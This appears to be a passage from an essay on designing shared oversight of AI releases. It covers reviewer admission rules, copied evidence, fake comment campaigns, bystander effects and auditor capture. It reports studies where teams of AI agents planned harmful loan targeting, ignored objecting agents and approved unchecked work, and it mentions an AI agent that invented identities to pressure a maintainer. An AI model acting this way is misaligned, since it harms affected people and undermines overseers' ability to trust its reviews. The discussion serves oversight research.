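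A closed list is probably the best defence for a small group that makes important decisions, but it gives power to whoever keeps the list. In the five-reviewer release decision, the company's safety team and board committee have two of the five votes, and a release needs four. If the company kept the list, it could add two friendly reviewers and have the four votes it needs. Requiring approval from four-fifths of the reviewers, instead of a fixed four, would make this harder, but the company could still reach the threshold by adding ten friendly reviewers, which would give it 12 of 15 votes.

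### Copies that add votes but no evidence

Ten AI agents can belong to ten different companies and still depend on a single source, as when payment monitors all read the same invoice. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the question beyond what earlier reports contain, even if its author, wording and argument are different. This can happen without dishonesty, for example when an operator sends one document to several agents and counts their answers.

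Bara proved that comparing reports alone can't always show whether they come from separate sources. Two identical reports may come from one source or from two, and these cases justify different degrees of confidence. A rule based only on the reports must assign both cases the same confidence, so it is wrong in at least one of them, even if it also accounts for how accurate each report is.

Suppose two agents both report that a model is dangerous. Each report has a 70% chance of being right, and dangerous and safe models are equally common. If the second agent copied the first, the chance that the model is dangerous is 70%. If the agents worked independently, both would be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so the chance is 49/(49 + 9), or about 84.5%. A reader who doesn't know whether the second agent copied the first could estimate 77%, but that would be about seven percentage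 points off in either case.

Bara also tested what happens when a system counts copies as separate evidence. A small language model read short invented memos and estimated a company's revenue. A simple program combined the estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range did so 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, it did so only 26% of the time, because each extra estimate narrowed the range but hardly improved the combined estimate's accuracy. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, the range contained the true revenue 93% of the time.

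Rereading a memo added a little information because the model made somewhat different mistakes each time. But its mistakes across readings of the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72, and the readings also shared any flaws in the memo. With Bara's estimates, the formula for the effective number of overseers implies that 32 reports on one memo were worth about 1.2 reports on separate memos.

One defence is to group reports that look alike and count each group once. Bara tried this with a program that compared the text of the agents' explanations. Changing only the wording of the explanations changed the program's count of sources by 1.4 on average, while increasing the true number of sources from one to four changed it by 0.04. At every setting, the program either merged at least 85% of the pairs of reports that came from different sources or separated at least 85% of the pairs that came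 from the same source.

These results come from one small model and one kind of memo, and Bara chose the wording to mislead the program. A better program might do better on ordinary reports, but the theorem rules out one that always works.

The group therefore has to ask agents which sources they used when it lists what each overseer depends on. But if independent reports get more weight, agents and their operators have a reason to hide what they copied, and Bara leaves open how to make them tell the truth. It is safer for the group to obtain the evidence itself and give different pieces to different agents.

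### False crowds and human reviewers

Invented people can influence a decision without having a vote. For years, a volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems include. According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending small, harmless changes in October 2021. The following spring, accounts with other names complained on the project's mailing list that changes took too long and urged Collin to hand over control.

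By the end of 2022, Jia Tan was a co-maintainer and could add code without anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that used the software. The engineer Andres Freund found it about a month later, after it had reached test versions of some Linux systems.

Cox thinks the accounts that pressed Collin were probably fakes, because many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. That is good circumstantial evidence but not proof. If Cox is right, the fake supporters helped the attacker by influencing the one person who decided who else could approve code. In July 2026, an AI agent also invented identities to pressure a software maintainer.

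The number of fake participants can be much larger when a public body invites comments. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. An investigation by New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). An industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of them, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. That is about 50 cents per comment. One college student apparently submitted another 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

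The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about their contractors' fraud. Three contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. That is only slightly more than the industry group had spent, and the agreement came four years after the comments.

It is less clear whether AI has made such campaigns worse. In June 2025, Southern California's air-quality agency voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. Most items on its agenda get fewer than ten. The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed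 that they had written and three knew nothing about the letters sent in their names.

Five replies are too few to show how many of the comments were false. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing about their letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign. He says the company contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4% of them would have had to respond to produce the comments.

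The effect on the vote is uncertain too. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, quotes agency insiders who were almost certain that the emails influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and the consultant behind the campaign says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. Twenty-two state and local officials asked for a formal investigation in March 2026, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules.

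There is also some evidence against a general flood of AI-written comments. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that an AI detector classified very few comments from two recent FCC proceedings as AI-written. However, one proceeding had only 61 comments, and few people may have had a reason to fake comments in either.

People faked public comments on net neutrality without modern AI, but AI can write a different letter for each invented sender, so that officials can no longer spot a campaign by its repeated wording. Reviewers of an AI model would do better to read comments for facts and arguments and ignore how many people seem to agree, because 20,000 letters that make the same argument give them only one argument to check.

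### Admission rules for the five reviewers

The five reviewers should start with a closed list that names each organisation and whoever controls it. No outside party should control more than one vote. If the owner of one evaluator buys the other, the two should share a vote until the group finds a replacement. Each reviewer can use as many AI agents as it likes, but it still casts one vote.

The company already has two votes, so it needs two of the three outside reviewers to approve a release. Changing the list should be at least as hard. The following rules would achieve that:

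| Change | Who may propose it | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Add a reviewer | The company or any reviewer | Two of the three outside reviewers |
| Replace or remove an outside evaluator | The company or any reviewer | The other evaluator and the government institute |
| Replace the government institute | The government | The legislature, by changing the law that gives the institute its vote |
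| Change who sits on the safety team or board committee | The company | The company, which can't create extra votes by doing so |

Under these rules, the company can't change the list by winning over just one outside reviewer. If it won over two, it would already have the four votes it needs for a release, so changing the list wouldn't make a release easier to get approved. When the group adds a sixth reviewer, it should raise the requirement from four approvals to five. Otherwise, a friendly sixth reviewer would leave the company needing only one of the original outsiders.

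The outsiders could abuse these rules too. The government institute and one evaluator could remove the other evaluator and appoint an ally. But they would gain little. Under a 4-of-5 rule, any two reviewers can already block a release, and the three outsiders would still need a vote from the company to approve one.

Changes to the list should apply only to models that the company submits afterwards. Otherwise, the company could replace each reviewer who refused a model and have the replacement vote on the same model. Even if all reviewers were honest and independently erred 10% of the time, allowing one replacement per seat would raise the share of dangerous models released from 0.05% to 0.55%. If the company could try up to ten reviewers for each seat, the share would reach 43%.

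An empty seat should count as a refusal, so that the company gains nothing by ending an evaluator's contract or access to the model. The outside reviewers could choose a substitute in advance so that an evaluator's bankruptcy doesn't delay releases for months.

These rules need to be in a law, a licence or contracts that the outside evaluators can enforce, because the company could rewrite them if they were only in its own policies. The group should publish the list and number each version, and every signed verdict should include the number of the version it was cast under. If the government institute counts the votes, the other reviewers should keep their own signed copies of the list, so that the institute can't quietly drop a reviewer from it.

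## Keeping someone responsible for the outcome

A membership list determines who may vote on a release, but it doesn't ensure that any voter will test the model as a whole or report a problem that four other reviewers could also have noticed. People do less about a problem because others could deal with it too, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. AI agents working in teams can do the same.

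### Bystanders who could not see each other

Darley and Latané staged a medical emergency to measure the effect (*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968). Each student sat alone in a room and discussed college life over an intercom with what seemed to be one, two or five other students. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing about it.

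| Bystanders, including the student | Students tested | Reported the seizure before the voice cut off | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students who did nothing still cared about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were still undecided, torn between this concern and fear of overreacting. Students in the larger groups also said that the presence of others had not affected what they did, although they had helped less often than students in smaller groups. Asking overseers whether they rely on each other may therefore be a poor way to find out.

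The victim's chance of getting help differs from each bystander's chance of helping, because any one of the bystanders can help. If each of n bystanders helps with probability P, independently of the rest, at least one helps with probability 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With the percentages in the table, that is 85% for one bystander, 86% for two and 84% for five. The extra bystanders made help no more likely, and they made it slower. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had helped, while nobody in the five-person condition had.

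Evidence from real streets is more encouraging. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues) examined surveillance video of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated arguments to serious violence. In 91% of them, at least one bystander stepped in, for example by calming an aggressor or pulling two people apart. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four of them intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%.

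The two studies are compatible, because each person can be less likely to help in a larger group while the group still usually helps. About three-quarters of the bystanders in the videos did nothing, but so many people were present that somebody nearly always acted. People on a street can also see whether anyone has stepped in, which the students could not. That probably explains part of the difference, although the video study didn't test it. Overseers of an AI system are often more like the students. An outside evaluator who finds something odd usually can't tell whether the developer's staff have already reported it, and may reasonably guess that they have.

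### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) describes a game in which this kind of inaction follows from ordinary self-interest. N overseers have all noticed the same problem, and they decide at the same time, without talking, whether to deal with it. Any one of them can do so alone, but whoever acts is worse off by c, for example because of a week of extra work or a quarrel with the developer. If nobody acts, each of them is worse off by b, which is more than c.

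Let q be the chance that any one overseer does nothing. An overseer who acts loses c for certain. One who does nothing loses b only if the other N − 1 also do nothing, which happens with probability qᴺ⁻¹. If acting were clearly better, everyone would act, and then each could safely leave it to the others. If doing nothing were clearly better, nobody would act, and then each would want to. When everyone behaves alike, the only stable value of q is the one that makes the two choices equally costly:

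c = b × qᴺ⁻¹, so q = (c/b)^(1/(N − 1)).

All N overseers do nothing with probability qᴺ, which is

(c/b)^(N/(N − 1)).

The table shows what happens when acting costs a fifth as much as the harm it prevents.

| Overseers | Chance that a particular one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 20%, the ratio of c to b. Each overseer's expected loss is c, the same as if all of them had acted. Five overseers therefore have a combined expected loss of 5c, when one volunteer could have solved the problem at a loss of only c.

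With N overseers, there are N better outcomes, in each of which only one overseer acts. Diekmann (1993) points out that groups usually can't reach these outcomes without coordination. *Fairness versus efficiency* explains that everyone has to guess correctly what the others will do. Naming the volunteer in advance means they no longer have to guess.

Making it easier to report a problem also helps. If reporting took a tenth of the effort, so that c/b fell from 0.2 to 0.02, the chance that none of the five overseers reported the problem would drop from 13% to 0.8%. A short form that any reviewer can send without asking permission might do more good than adding a sixth reviewer.

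The game predicts poorly how people act in emergencies. It predicts that victims are less likely to get help in larger groups, but in Darley and Latané's experiment their chances stayed about the same, and in the street videos they improved. The game assumes that helping is equally burdensome for everyone, that people can't communicate, and that they have no sympathy for the victim. It fits best where those assumptions are nearly true, as with a dull task that nobody owns and that can be neglected without anyone seeing.

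### When a second checker helps

Checking somebody else's work is often that kind of task. In 2018, the psychologist Dietlind Cymek asked people to monitor an automated system while they did other work. People who thought a partner was also monitoring the system checked it less often than people who worked alone. Cheng's model of team monitoring predicts the same result, although in the model team members check less because they fear punishment less.

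Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed one, the first nurse says something like "this should be five millilitres" and the second confirms it. Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give about 5,000 doses at a children's hospital and reported their findings in 2021. The nurses nearly always carried out the required double checks, but only about 1% of those checks were independent. The required checks made no detectable difference to the number of errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, though they may have had more time then.

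The study included too few independent checks to show how well they work. In principle they should help a lot, because two nurses who work separately should seldom miss the same wrong dose. If the second nurse just accepts the first one's answer, the check wastes the second nurse's time. For AI oversight, this is a reason to make reviewers record their own verdicts before they read anyone else's.

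The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Guards may leave the work to each other, as bystanders do. Each new guard is also another possible insider, and a single corrupt guard may be enough to let a thief in. If one guard in 100 is corrupt, a site with five guards has a 5% chance of employing at least one corrupt guard, and a site with twenty has an 18% chance. Sagan also worried that managers who feel well protected take more risks.

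A company that expects five reviewers to catch any problem may submit a model it would have held back if it had been deciding alone. This could cancel out the benefit of shared oversight even if every reviewer works hard. The risk from a corrupt insider depends on what that person can do without help from others. If a release needs approval from four of five reviewers, one corrupt reviewer can't approve it, but one corrupt evaluator with a copy of the model's weights can leak them.

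### Teams of AI agents that cut corners

Developers train AI models to behave well and then test them mostly one at a time. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still behave well when they work in a team. They gave 12 tasks both to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a plan for a client whose goal made illegal or harmful methods tempting. In the other two, a software team wrote a program whose commercial goal conflicted with safety.

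In one scenario, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans and mentioned that poorer customers, who often pay late fees, were the most profitable. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target them and proposed products that would help customers build credit. A team of agents running on the same model planned to find poorer customers by postcode, keep them refinancing, and prepare documents to defend the practice to regulators. On scales from 0 to 1, Shen and colleagues gave the single agent 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business value. They gave the team 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business value.

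Across the 12 tasks, teams of Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Part of the ethics gap came from refusals, which received perfect ethics scores and were more common from single agents. Excluding refusals reduced the gap in the consulting tasks from 2.92 points to 2.27 on a seven-point scale. An AI model assigned the ethics scores, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a single agent or a team wrote each one. Single agents' proposals received an average rating of 0.72, and teams' proposals received 0.38.

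The transcripts suggest how it happened. A manager agent split each job into parts, and the agents that received a narrow part, such as financial projections, mostly didn't consider whether the whole plan was ethical. When an agent did object, others ignored its emails or stopped writing to it. In the software team, one agent proposed ranking news articles in a way that maximised misinformation, and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method, but approved the proposal without mentioning that the two conflicted. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work.

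The ethics gap between teams and single agents depended much more on the model than on the team's structure. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on one of the software tasks, but stayed at 0.14 on the other. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, in GPT-4.1's case because single agents also scored badly. Teams are therefore not always less careful than single agents, but testing a single agent doesn't show whether a team will be less careful.

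### Less testing, less noticing, less fixing

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using five Claude models. In their main task, the agents had to write a program that reads hospital records and decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on these records, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients that the finished program would treat.

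Single agents wrote some of the programs, and teams wrote others, with a project manager dividing the work among eight coders. Teams had a lower average safety score than single agents with all five models. The gap was largest, at 59 percentage points, with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model. It was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

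An AI model then read every agent's transcript and recorded whether anyone in the run had tested the complete program on real data, whether anyone had noticed it was missing sepsis cases, and whether anyone had tried to fix that. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than single agents. Some agents saw the problem and said it was someone else's to fix or didn't need fixing, while others said nothing.

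Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, averaged over the five models. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, only 4 points of the difference remained, so these behaviours account for 84% of it. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but it doesn't prove cause. The researchers randomly assigned agents to work alone or in teams, but they only observed which agents tested the program, so runs with more testing may have differed in other ways too.

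The coders may have acted reasonably, since each had a defined piece of work and developers train agents to follow instructions and not to meddle outside them. An agent that rewrote its colleagues' code whenever it disagreed with them would be dangerous in other ways. The team failed because nobody's instructions covered the whole program.

### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways of making teams as safe as single agents. The next table shows how much the main ones raised the safety score compared with an ordinary team, averaged over the five models. The second task was to build a program that recommends news articles. In that task, safety meant avoiding misinformation, and the commercial goal was to attract views.

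| Arrangement | Gain on the sepsis task (points) | Gain on the news task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The project manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any coder's files. The project manager wrote the specification at the start and gave it to every coder. The specification hardly changed how often teams tested their program, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious about its own part. That may be why the safety lead and the specification were most reliable together.

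Peer review did not reliably close the gap, whether each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed each other or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system didn't reliably close it either, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. That last result is the most useful for designing oversight, because people are so often told that safety is everyone's responsibility. Making coders refer their concerns to the manager also didn't work reliably, perhaps because a coder has to notice a problem before it can refer it.

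On the news task, a safety lead alone added only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Ordinary teams were already fairly safe there, and someone noticed harm in just 7% of their runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. Testing, noticing and fixing explained only 16% of the gap between teams and single agents, and even that might be chance. Something else made the teams less safe than single agents, and naming a lead did little to change it.

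The scores also measure just one kind of error. A program that treats every patient gets a perfect safety score, and nearly a third of the sepsis runs got one. Some of the improvement therefore comes from accepting more wrong blocks in exchange for fewer wrong approvals, which here means treating patients who don't have sepsis. All the models came from Anthropic, which also employs two of the researchers. Since the gap varied so much between models in both studies, the same remedies may work differently on other companies' models.

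A third set of tests gives some support for having a named lead. On the consulting tasks from the earlier study, teams of Opus 4.1 agents with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command scored better on ethics than a single agent. Adding a specification improved their scores further.

### Being able to prevent harm

Logicians define responsibility more strictly. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count a party as responsible for an outcome if at some point it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused when two or more parties are responsible for the same outcome. In their example, the US Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for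 the bill's failure, and each can blame the other.

Naumov and Tao proved that when two parties take turns and can see each other's moves, the process can rule out diffused responsibility only if one of them can dictate the result. With more parties, the process must always reach a point where one of them can choose any of the options, which they call an elected dictatorship. The result doesn't cover simultaneous votes, such as a majority vote on paper ballots.

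Simultaneous votes can leave nobody responsible for the outcome. Suppose a release needs approval from four of five reviewers, and the votes are sealed. No single reviewer can be sure of preventing the release, because the other four may approve it. If a dangerous model is released, no reviewer is responsible in the sense that they could have been sure of stopping it. If each reviewer had a veto, all five would be responsible, because any of them could have stopped the release.

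*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, a later paper by Naumov and Mohsen, treats shared responsibility as a protection. An arrangement provides k-oversight if, whenever harm occurs, at least k parties could each have prevented it. In one example, three factories must each dump waste into one of two nearby lakes, and the fish die in any lake that receives two loads. None of the factories can guarantee that all the fish survive if they choose at the same time, but if they take turns, a company that owns the last two to choose always can. The paper also proves that k parties are enough whenever k-oversight is possible. A designer who wants each of two parties to be able to prevent any harm therefore needs only two parties, provided that each controls the right decisions.

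These definitions concern what parties can do, but the bystander studies examined whether people acted. Every student in the larger groups could have fetched help. All eight coders in the sepsis teams could edit the shared files, but often none of them tested the program. An arrangement may meet the definition of 5-oversight while all five overseers wait for each other to act. Srinivasan and colleagues note this difference between ability and action, although they agree with Naumov and Tao that giving one agent authority over the outcome can help.

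A designer can pursue both papers' aims by giving many parties the power to prevent harm and only one the duty to look for it.

### Who gets the blame

If nobody is made responsible for the outcome in advance, people will decide whom to blame after something goes wrong. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 people to imagine a bank employee who processes loans with a partner, either a human or an AI system. Something goes wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and it isn't clear which of the two caused it.

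In all four experiments, people held the human employee more responsible when the partner was an AI, although earlier research on errors by AI systems often found that people blame the machine. The difference was between 7 and 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and it appeared even when people imagined themselves as the employee, where self-interest should have pushed them towards blaming the AI. They seemed to reason that an AI system has less freedom to choose what it does, so the human must have been in charge.

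These were imagined cases from one industry, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance. They also measured judgements after the event, so they didn't test whether an employee who expects the blame would check the AI's work more carefully. In the volunteer's dilemma, expecting blame would raise b, the loss from doing nothing, making action more likely.

The greater danger is that a company has a human oversee an AI system mainly to take the blame. The human testers in Anthropic's Claude Code study approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. Holding such a person responsible for every command wouldn't make anyone safer unless the person also had the time, information and authority to catch the dangerous ones.

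### One party with a duty to act

The evidence suggests that shared oversight should allow many parties to object but name one that must act. This keeps the benefit of additional reviewers while removing the named party's reason to wait for someone else. That party should be a person or a single agent, because giving the duty to a committee leaves its members in the same position as the five bystanders.

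The safety lead in the sepsis experiment knew the safety goal for the whole program, was responsible for making sure the finished program met it, and could change anyone's work. Without the authority to make changes, the lead would have been another reviewer, and reviewers did little good. A duty that covers only one part of the system would also leave no one responsible for problems between the parts.

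In the five-reviewer release decision, the duties might look like this:

| Task | Who may object | Who must act | What that party has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model as a whole | Any reviewer | The head of the company's safety team | Test the exact version that the company will release, with its safeguards, and send the results to the other reviewers |
| Answering objections | Any reviewer | The head of the company's safety team | Before the vote, fix the problem or explain in writing why the model is safe without a fix |
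| Closing the vote | Any reviewer | A named official at the government institute | Confirm that every reviewer has received each objection and its answer, then count the signed verdicts |

The head of the safety team is best placed to do the first two tasks because that team sees the most evidence and can change or withdraw the model. An outside evaluator would be more independent but couldn't fix problems. Classified results are an exception to the third task because the institute can't send them to everyone. It could still say that it has a serious objection and describe the kind of risk.

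Reviewers should give their first verdicts before they see anyone else's, so that the checks are independent. After that, they should see every objection and whether someone has answered it. The students on the intercom couldn't tell whether anyone had responded, so any of them could imagine that help was already on its way.

### Whether this brings back a single point of failure

Relying on one named party seems to defeat the purpose of sharing oversight. That party may be tired, absent, mistaken or under pressure from an employer. The others may also relax once they know somebody else has the job, much as agencies in Ting's model leave work to another agency with the right aims.

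The volunteer's dilemma gives a rough idea of when naming a responsible party is still worthwhile. With five overseers, no named party and c/b at 0.2, nobody acts 13% of the time. If one overseer is named and the other four then do nothing, problems go unhandled whenever the named overseer fails to act. Naming someone therefore helps if that overseer fails 5% of the time, but makes things worse if they fail 20% of the time. At a 20% failure rate, it roughly breaks even if each of the other four still independently acts 10% of the time, since 0.2 × 0.9⁴ is about 13%. Naming a party is therefore a mistake if that party is unreliable and everyone else stops paying attention. Planted test cases can show whether either is happening.

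The person with the duty to act should not have an exclusive right to decide. The head of the safety team has to answer objections but has only a share in one of the five votes, and can't remove an objection from the record. A dishonest head could write misleading answers, but three other reviewers would still have to accept them. A lone objector can't hold up the release forever, because the vote goes ahead once the reviewers have read both sides.

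The default when the named party does nothing also matters, and in a release decision it can be safe. If the head of the safety team never tests the model or never answers an objection, the institute doesn't close the vote, and the company doesn't release the model. At worst, the failure wrongly blocks a release, which the company has every reason to fix quickly.

Doing nothing is much more dangerous when a model is already in use and someone reports that it is causing harm. The named party then needs a deputy and a deadline. If the named party hasn't confirmed within, say, 15 minutes that they are handling the report, the duty passes to the deputy, and everyone involved can see this. This works better than giving both the duty from the start, because only one person has it at any moment and neither can assume that the other is handling the report. The deputy should work from a different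 office and use a different alert system, because otherwise one power cut could stop alerts from reaching either of them.

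## Preventing capture and the choice of lenient overseers

When one named party must act, a company also knows whom to influence. It can usually capture an overseer without a bribe, by offering future contracts, better access to its models or a well-paid job. An overseer who works beside the company's staff every day may also start to see things their way. Sharing oversight can make capture harder or much easier, depending on how many overseers must approve and who picks them.

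### The price of an approval

Suppose an interested party could win over each of five reviewers separately, for $1 million, $2 million, $4 million, $8 million and $20 million, in money or favours of equal value. The party might be a developer seeking approval for a dangerous model that honest reviewers would refuse, or a competitor trying to block a safe model that honest reviewers would approve.

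| Approvals required | Lowest price of getting a dangerous model approved | Lowest price of getting a safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | $1 million | $35 million |
| 2 of 5 | $3 million | $15 million |
| 3 of 5 | $7 million | $7 million |
| 4 of 5 | $15 million | $3 million |
| 5 of 5 | $35 million | $1 million |

Requiring more approvals protects against capture by the developer but makes sabotage by a competitor easier. For a release, the developer is probably the bigger worry, since it has the most to gain and deals with the reviewers constantly.

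The developer may also start with some of the votes, as the company does in the five-reviewer release decision, where it holds two. If it would cost $2 million and $3 million to win over the two outside evaluators and $20 million to win over the government institute, the company could secure approval under a 4-of-5 rule for $5 million. Under a unanimity rule, it would have to spend $25 million.

Capture becomes much easier if a release needs only one approval and the company picks who gives it. The company then has to win over only the most lenient overseer, and each added overseer gives it another chance of finding a lenient one. If the price of buying each overseer's approval is equally likely to be anything from zero to $10 million, the cheapest of n overseers costs $10 million/(n + 1) on average. That is $5 million with one overseer, $1.7 million with five and $0.9 million with ten. If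 all of them had to approve, the average total would be $25 million with five and $50 million with ten.

A company can end up with a lenient evaluator even when everyone involved is honest. Honest evaluators disagree about how hard a test should be, and a company that hires the one with the easiest test gets much the same result as if it had paid for leniency. Evaluators who need customers will notice that easier tests sell better, which gives them a reason to make their own tests easier.

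If any one of several bodies can publish a warning or take the company to court, the company has to win over all of them to keep a problem hidden.

### Splitting what each regulator knows

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that dividing information between regulators can also make secret deals harder. In its model, a firm knows things about itself that the government doesn't, and regulators sometimes find evidence of them. A regulator can hide evidence but can't invent it. The firm may pay a regulator to hide evidence, so the government has to make reporting it at least as rewarding. A regulator who sees all the evidence can hide all of it, so that regulator's silence is very valuable to the firm.

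A simplified example shows why splitting the evidence helps. A developer gains $10 million if a model passes two tests, and each test independently has a 50% chance of revealing a danger. If one regulator runs both tests, the developer would pay up to $10 million for the regulator's silence, so the government has to offer slightly more than that as a reward for reporting a danger. The regulator finds at least one danger 75% of the time, so the government pays about $7.5 million on average.

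If each test goes to a different regulator, one who finds a danger can hide only that result, and there is still a 50% chance that the other will report a danger. The regulator's silence is therefore worth only $5 million to the developer, so a reward just above that is enough to make the regulator report the danger. On average the two regulators find one danger between them, so the government pays about $5 million, a third less than before.

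The example assumes that the regulators don't collude. If they compared results before reporting, one might learn that the other had found nothing. Its silence would then be worth the full $10 million, twice the reward for honesty. The same would be true if the developer knew both results and could prove them. If employing the second regulator costs more than the $2.5 million saved on rewards, the government would do better with one regulator and a larger reward.

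The model also doesn't cover AI evaluators who avoid finding evidence by running an easy test, which leaves them with nothing to hide. Splitting the work has another drawback for AI, because some dangers are visible only when someone reads all the evidence together. The five reviewers can get most of the benefits of both working separately and pooling evidence if they submit their signed verdicts and evidence before comparing notes, because by the time they talk it is too late to sell their silence.

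### Factories that hired their own auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay overseers comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

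But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Some people in the industry said an audit report cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Audits often sold for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. Their experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put 233 plants under the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

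- A random draw, and not the plant, decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, set high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to retake a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were, judged by those repeat visits.

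Auditors knew how likely a recheck was but not which readings the agency would retake. If an auditor falsified ten readings, there was about an 89% chance that the agency would retake at least one.

Near the end of the second year, the agency also rechecked some plants under the old system so the researchers could compare the two. Under the old system, 29% of audit reports falsely showed a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably attracted less attention than very low ones would have. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors reported readings 50% to 70% higher than under the old system.

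Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported more honestly under the new one, in which the plant no longer chose and paid them and somebody checked their reports. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visit, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

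Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or rechecking achieved alone. The accuracy bonus came a year later, and some evidence suggests it had its own benefit, but the experiment didn't randomize it separately. A law that copied only the random assignment might therefore achieve much less.

### Copying the Gujarat system for AI

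All four changes have an equivalent for AI evaluators, though each would be harder to make.

| Change in Gujarat | Equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A public body draws evaluators from a list of qualified ones | Few organisations can test the strongest models well |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Developers pay a levy, and the public body pays the evaluators | It is hard to know in advance how much work a new model will need |
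| Unannounced rechecks of 20% of readings | A second evaluator reruns a random fifth of the tests | The developer has to keep the same version of the model available |
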